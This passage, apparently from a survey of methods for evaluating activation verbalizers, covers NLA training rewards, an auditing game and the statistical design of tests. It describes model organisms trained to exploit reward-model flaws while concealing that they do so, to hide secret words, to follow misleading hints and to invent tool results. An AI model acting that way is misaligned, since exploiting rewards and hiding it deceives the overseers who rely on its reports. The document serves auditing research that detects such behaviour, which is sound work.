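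Scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare types of NLA. They used it to study a cheaper way of reading long transcripts, in which the NLA describes the average of w neighboring activations:

average = (1/w) · (h₁/‖h₁‖ + h₂/‖h₂‖ + … + h_w/‖h_w‖)

Averaging over a window of tokens preserves information that is present at every token but dilutes information that is present at only one. Signs of fabrication became more frequent as the window grew, until the window was longer than the invented passage. The secret words of taboo models became harder to find as soon as the window grew beyond one token, because they appear mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. An auditor who averages over long passages to save money may therefore find a fabrication but miss a secret word.

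Researchers can use the hint and fabrication tests on stronger models if those models sometimes follow misleading hints or invent results in these tasks. But researchers must collect new examples for each target model, so scores for different models come from different questions.

### Longer training and rewards for true claims

After the early gains that all of the tests shared, longer training affected them differently:

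| Change after the first 100 steps | Tests |
|---|---|
| Improved for most of the remaining training | Secret words; concepts that the researchers added by steering |
| Little change | Influence of a hint; age of a blogger |
| Declined | Period of a book; methods for solving math problems |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA may still be learning to report secret words, and that the activations may contain little about a blogger's age. Even Opus, working from the text, was much worse at inferring age than at inferring the other two facts.

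The declines in the last row mean that training an NLA until reconstruction stops improving may make it worse at the task an auditor needs it for. Bazzani and Mossing recommend evaluating NLAs on many different tests.

They also tried to reduce false claims by rewarding true ones. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the source text and four possible continuations, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The training algorithm added

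β · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, with β = 0.0213 so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in the total. An explanation with a score of 5 gained nothing, and one with a lower score lost reward.

Using this reward throughout training led to explanations with fewer false claims, but it also made them vague. For a text about a Korean language program that was giving out Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned the University of California, Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the extra reward wrote "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

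Using the reward for only the last 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The only notable loss was in detecting concepts added by steering.

The judge's instructions excluded claims about the model's inner state from the score because the judge could not check them, but these are the claims an auditor needs most. Rewarding accurate claims about the text might also make the verbalizer more accurate about the model, but results on the hint test, which concerns the model's processing, did not improve. The reward could even make an explanation more misleading, if readers see that its claims about the text are correct and then trust its unchecked claims about the model.

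### A secret objective

Unlike the tests so far, which score single descriptions, an auditing game requires an investigator to work out what is wrong with a whole model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret objective related to reward models, the models developers use to score answers during training. Researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 flaws shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

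The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model organism, inspect it with tools and submit a report. To win, it had to do more than find odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It had to establish that the model knew these behaviors exploited known flaws in reward models.

According to Anthropic, investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for investigators without an NLA. In a typical win, the investigator asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. The NLA's text described the behavior as a known reward model bias. Investigators with an NLA did not find significantly more odd behaviors, but the NLA helped them connect those behaviors to their common cause.

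A success rate of 13% is low for one audit, but an auditor can run several. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one win in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

compared with about 26% at a success rate of 3%. The auditor would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones.

The NLA's usefulness depended on which training data investigators could search. When they could search the early training documents, they often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA provided no benefit. When they could search all of the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, where the study did not appear, and the NLA helped.

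Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers had added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier instructions gave it too little weight. That is reasonable for testing a tool that reads internals, but it makes the win rates depend on accepting the NLA's text as evidence.

### Where the secret came from

The NLA's own training texts did not mention the fictional study, but the NLA began as a copy of the model organism, which had learned about it. The activation may have encoded that the model was exploiting a flaw in reward models, or it may have encoded only chocolate and recipes, with the verbalizer adding the rest from what the model organism had learned about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that training the NLA drew out the model organism's hidden knowledge, a conclusion compatible with both explanations.

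The results for different layers are some evidence that the activation mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If those NLAs also began as copies of the model organism, they had learned about the same study, so detecting a bias was evidently not enough to make them mention the study.

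This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the NLAs had separate training. Mentions of reward models also rose sharply halfway through the successful NLA's training and then fell, which the researchers can't explain. Swapping the models would be a more direct test:

| The NLA began as a copy of | The activations come from | What mentions of reward model bias would suggest |
|---|---|---|
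| The model organism | The model organism | The information could come from either source. |
| The model organism | Ordinary Haiku 3.5, processing the same recipe | The verbalizer is supplying the information. |
| Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | The model organism | The activation is supplying the information. |

A failure in the last row would be hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that never learned about the study may be unable to describe it. NLAs that came from the original models succeeded in this kind of test when they named the secret words of taboo models.

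An auditor who only wants to find the secret may not care whether it came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so anything its weights retain about the study is a clue to what the model organism learned. But if the weights are enough, reading activations may be unnecessary, and training a copy to describe ordinary text might reveal the secret with less work. The source matters more if the auditor claims that the model was thinking about reward models when it added chocolate to a particular recipe, because information stored in the verbalizer's weights can't support that claim.

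The auditing game used only one model organism. A broader comparison could use the 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for AuditBench. These models have hidden behaviors that they don't disclose when asked.

A trained-in objective, like the secret words of taboo models, may also be unusually easy to notice. For example, a mention of reward models stands out in a conversation about omelettes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the causes in their own test were ordinary features of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so NLA output that included them repeated what the investigator could already see.

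They also questioned how much NLAs had contributed to four published investigations, including those into the replies in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without any NLA text, and asked for five possible causes. For every behavior and both models, the cause that researchers had found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the replies in Russian, it was Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts.

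An NLA could still have helped by making one of several guesses seem more likely. Showing this would require comparing how often investigators who have the NLA's text choose the right cause with how often investigators who have only a list of guesses do.

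## What the cases share, and how to design an evaluation from them

In every test so far, a verbalizer could give the right answer without reporting the target model's internal state. For each test, the table lists the strongest rival explanation and a control for it. To pass, a verbalizer has to do better than the control, not just score well.

| Test | Quantity it can measure | Strongest rival explanation | Control | If the verbalizer passes | If it fails |
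|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts about something named in a text | Encoded content | It recovers the name and adds the fact from memory. | Ask the same model from the text alone. | The activation provides something this model can't get from the text. | There is no evidence of access beyond the text. |
| Planted facts and secret words | Target-only knowledge | It guesses, or has learned the fact itself. | Use activations from a model that lacks the fact. | The fact came from the target's weights. | If a probe finds the fact, the verbalizer missed it. |
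| The same words in different situations | Encoded content | It recovers earlier text. | Match the preceding sentences too. | Its answer reflects more than nearby text. | It follows nearby text, or the activation doesn't encode the difference. |
| Reconstruction of the activation | Encoded content, in total | The explanation just repeats the input. | Reconstruct from the input text. | The explanation conveys more than the input text does, though its claims may be false. | A copy of the input would do as well. |
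| True accounts among close false ones | Input content | The reader recognizes the wording. | Swap the explanation and paraphrase the true account. | A reader can learn such details from the explanation. | A reader can't rely on it for such details. |
| Hidden steps in math problems | Information in use | It invents steps that fit the problem and the answer. | Compare edits to this explanation with edits to others. | The explanation points to something that affects the answer. | It missed the steps, or the model has not taken them yet. |
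| Unspoken awareness of being tested | Encoded content that varies with a belief | It responds to format or topic. | Vary the format and the evidence of a test separately. | Its text follows the evidence of a test. | It doesn't track the belief, or the belief didn't change. |
| Effects of hints and prompt edits | Counterfactual behavior | A reader can infer the effect from the transcript. | Give the same reader only the transcript. | Its text helps predict what the model would do. | Its text adds nothing to the transcript for this question. |
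| Invented results after a tool fails | Encoded content | It recovers the error message and infers the rest. | Keep the error but supply the real value. | Its text distinguishes invented values from real ones. | It may be responding to the error message. |
| Audits for a secret objective | Usefulness to an auditor | The verbalizer learned the secret in the same training. | Use activations from the ordinary model. | The activations supplied the clue. | The clue may have come from the verbalizer's weights. |

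### How researchers know the right answer

The tests differ most in where the right answer comes from. In tests that ask about attributes or mix true accounts with false ones, it comes from the text. The labels are therefore reliable, but a good reader of the text can do as well as any verbalizer. Researchers who plant a secret word know the answer because they chose it, though a planted secret may be easier to read than ordinary knowledge. In tests that use hints or prompt edits, researchers rerun the model, which shows what it would have done but not what it represented. In tests of whether a model is aware of being tested, they can only predict whether a measure should rise or fall, so they can compare conditions but can't tell whether any one statement is true.

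Denamganaï relates this difficulty to the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows when nobody can check its report. Anyone who labels statements about an activation as true or false has to solve this problem or assume it doesn't arise. In practice, researchers replace the question about the model's state with a similar one they can check. The design has to make clear how much the two questions differ.

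### Writing a claim that could be false

In an invented study, a user asks a model an exam question and adds "I think it's C", which is wrong. The model answers C. A researcher wants to know whether a verbalizer can reveal when the model internally represented C as wrong.

The researcher starts by writing down the claim that the verbalizer's text should support: "The model knew that its answer was wrong." The claim has to rule something out, unlike "The model is processing text", which is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim c is by

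I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is always true is worth 0 bits, and one that is true half the time is worth 1 bit.

Next, the researcher decides what observation would show that the claim is false. One test is to keep the user's remark and add "Give the correct answer even if you think I'm wrong." This is better than removing the remark, because removing it could change the answer even if the remark had persuaded the model that C was right. If the model still answers C after the added instruction, the claim is probably false. If it gives the right answer, it had that answer available despite the remark. This doesn't show that it had the right answer in mind when it originally wrote C, so the study's conclusion should be about knowledge that the model could have used.

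Answers vary between runs, so the researcher needs several runs per item and a gap between the two groups, like the 35-point gap that Karvonen and colleagues left between effective and ineffective edits. With 30 responses to each prompt, the difference between two frequencies has a standard error of at most 13 points, so an edit would rarely end up in the wrong group by chance. Karvonen and colleagues also removed edits that changed several things at once, and behavior that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna". Their overall findings were the same without these last filters. But a test made up of clear cases may overstate how well a tool would do on ambiguous ones.

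### Checking that the information is there

The researcher then trains a probe to distinguish activations where the model knew from activations where it did not. The researcher should test the probe on questions that were not in its training data, not just on new prompts. In the hint experiment, Denamganaï kept both versions of each question together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing the question. A classifier trained on the text with the same labels would show whether the probe relies on something visible in the text, such as the question's difficulty.

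Interventions need a similar check. Bazzani and Mossing left xylophones out of their steering test because adding the xylophone vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. If they had kept the concept, they might have blamed the NLA for failing to report something that wasn't there.

If the probe fails, the information may still be available elsewhere in the model. For six secret words, including "snow" and "ship", Bazzani and Mossing's NLA named the word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer, even though they had trained it on a later one.

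### Choosing a control for each rival

The researcher now lists the other ways to reach the right answer and picks a control for each.

| Another way to reach the right answer | Control | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the visible text | Text only | A judge sees the question, the remark and the answer, but no verbalizer text. |
| Guessing from the question put to the verbalizer | No activation | The verbalizer writes its text without an activation. |
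| Writing something that fits any activation | Swapped activation | The judge gets the verbalizer's text about another item. |
| Using the verbalizer's own knowledge | Mismatched knowledge | The target has learned the right answer, and the verbalizer has not. |
| Recovering nearby text | Matched tokens | Two copies of the target read the same prompt, and only one has learned the right answer. |

The text-only reader should have the same advantages as the verbalizer, including any labeled examples, and in an audit it should also be able to question the target. Denamganaï notes that in AuditBench, tools that used only a model's inputs and outputs did better than tools that read its internals.

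Researchers have to measure the score with swapped evidence, because it can be far from chance. In Denamganaï's lineups, chance was 0.5, but scores with swapped evidence ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. One reader scored 0.445 with the right explanations, which looks worse than guessing, but its score with swapped ones was 0.323, so the right explanations had helped.

If a test matches only a few words, an oracle can still use much of the remaining text. In a test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle had to identify the tokens before the probed ones in a model's reasoning. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was about 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model that saw only the probed words. The oracle was evidently recovering earlier text, so a strict test has to match that text too. The test in the last row of the table does this by putting the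 difference in the weights rather than in the text.

### Fixing the settings in advance

Researchers who choose the layer, number of tokens, question wording or scoring rule after seeing the results can create an effect by accident. Suppose the verbalizer's text made no difference and the judge's true accuracy was 0.70 under every setting. If a researcher tried 20 settings on 200 items and the errors were independent across settings, the best setting would score about 0.76 on average. Researchers should therefore choose the settings on a separate set of items from the one used for the final test.

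The verbalizer's prompts and settings should be tuned during that search, because a negative result from a poorly tuned verbalizer means little. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each of their tools. None of the tools improved the predictions even after this tuning, which makes the negative result more convincing.

If researchers widen the window, they also have to redo the text-only baseline. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations copied a run of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA reached about 0.8, so much of its score could have come from copying.

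The scoring rule should fit the intended use. Denamganaï ranks accounts within each conversation and then averages the results, which in effect allows a different cutoff for every conversation. Someone monitoring a model has to use one cutoff for all conversations, so a study of a monitoring tool should pool them before scoring. If the judge is a language model, it should be tested too. Denamganaï planted a signal in the evidence to confirm that the judges read it, and used a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the accounts, because language models can favor their own writing.

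Finally, the researcher should count false statements and silence separately. An explanation in the invented study might state that the model knew, state that it did not know, or leave the matter out. Counting the last two as the same answer would treat an omission by the verbalizer as evidence about the target. The verbalizer's confidence may not reveal such omissions. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the oracles that failed to name a concept were usually confident in their wrong answers, and removing the effect of some of their middle and later layers recovered the concept.

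### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the invented study has 200 items: 100 where the model knew that its answer was wrong and 100 where it did not. A judge reads the evidence for each item and answers yes or no. All of these results are made up:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.70 |
| Transcript and the verbalizer's text | 0.74 |
| Transcript and the verbalizer's text about another item | 0.69 |
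| Activation, read by a probe | 0.90 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so 0.74 looks good. But the judge gets 0.70 from the transcript alone, perhaps by telling easy questions from hard ones. The gain from the verbalizer is

Δ = 0.74 − max(0.70, 0.69) = 0.04

or eight more correct answers out of 200.

If the two scores came from separate sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be

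√(0.74 × 0.26 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.045

This gives a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.13, so there may be no real gain. But the judge answered the same items both times, which allows a more precise comparison. Items that the judge got right both times, or wrong both times, don't favor either kind of evidence. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that the judge got right once and wrong once, to check whether significantly more of them were right with one kind of evidence than with the other. Li and colleagues used this test to compare verbalizers with their text-only baseline, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

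Two very different sets of answers could produce the same scores:

| Right only with the verbalizer's text | Right only without it | Right both times | Wrong both times | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the text makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 139 | 51 | 2% |
| 34 | 26 | 114 | 26 | 37% |

In the first row, the text rarely changed the outcome but nearly always improved it when it did, which is fairly good evidence of a small gain. In the second, the text changed many outcomes in both directions, so the eight extra correct answers could easily be luck. Readers can't tell which happened if a paper gives only 0.74 and 0.70. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gain would need about 240 items if the text changes the outcome for 5% of them, but about 1,500 if it changes the outcome for 30%.

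These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the researcher made them by adding four different remarks to each of 50 questions, the results for one question would tend to agree. With m items per question and a correlation of ρ between their results, n items are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 200 items, m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, that is 80. Denamganaï's 388 hint lineups for Qwen came from 77 questions, and the paper warns that its intervals for them are somewhat narrow for this reason. Resampling whole questions instead of single items would avoid the problem.

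If the items are independent and the split was 34 to 26, the paired interval for the gain runs from about −0.04 to 0.12. The study hasn't shown that the verbalizer's text helps, but it hasn't ruled out a useful gain.

The probe's score of 0.90 shows that the activation holds information that separates the two groups. If a classifier trained on the transcript stayed near 0.70, this information would not be easy to get from the text. With the verbalizer's text, the judge would score only about 0.82 even at the top of the interval, so most likely the verbalizer leaves out much of the information the probe finds, or the judge fails to use it. None of these scores shows that the model used its knowledge when it decided to agree with the user.

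If the probe had scored 0.71 instead of 0.90, with everything else unchanged, the gain of four points would be just as uncertain, but there would no longer be a good reason to think the verbalizer is the problem. The activation may contain nothing useful beyond the transcript, and the verbalizer may be conveying all there is. It would then make more sense to try another layer or token position, whereas at 0.90 the researcher should work on the verbalizer or simply use the probe.

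The accuracy of 0.74 also hides what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Two patterns of answers would produce it:

| Judge | "Yes" when the model knew | "Yes" when it did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 48 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.74 |
| Less cautious | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 0.74 |

In real use, the groups would not be the same size. Suppose the model knew better in only 5% of its wrong answers. For the less cautious judge, the share of "yes" answers that are correct would be

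(0.05 × 0.74) / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.26) ≈ 13%

The cautious judge would do better but would miss about half of the cases. It made no false alarms in 100 items, but a judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At that rate, only 46% of the cautious judge's "yes" answers would be correct in real use.

### Which checks are cheap

Every study can include the text-only, no-activation and swapped-activation controls, because they only require more runs on items the researchers already have. Publishing the result for each item takes almost no extra work and lets others make the paired comparison. Small prompt edits are also easy to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt that had produced the unexpected Russian reply. The model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not the cause.

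Labels from reruns cost only a little more. Karvonen and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $2 to investigate one behavior with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. A weaker investigator may find less interesting behavior, but the labels are just as valid because they come from rerunning the target. Once researchers have labels, training a probe adds little work.

Some claims need a model organism. If a study claims that a verbalizer reports knowledge that only the target has, researchers have to ensure that the verbalizer lacks it. Li and colleagues suggest a possible alternative to a model organism, using facts from after the verbalizer's training cutoff but before the target's. This would require the verbalizer and target to be different models, and Li and colleagues' own attempt to have one model read another's activations mostly failed. A model organism is also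 the clearest way to test claims about a belief that the target neither expresses nor acts on, because it can provide a known answer for individual prompts.

Building an organism doesn't guarantee that the answer used to score the verbalizer is right. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the organism. Denamganaï cites Cooney and colleagues, who found that many of the organisms used as ground truth for detecting deception do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If the organism in the invented study had learned to answer C without keeping the knowledge that C was wrong, the test would mark a verbalizer wrong for correctly reporting no such knowledge.
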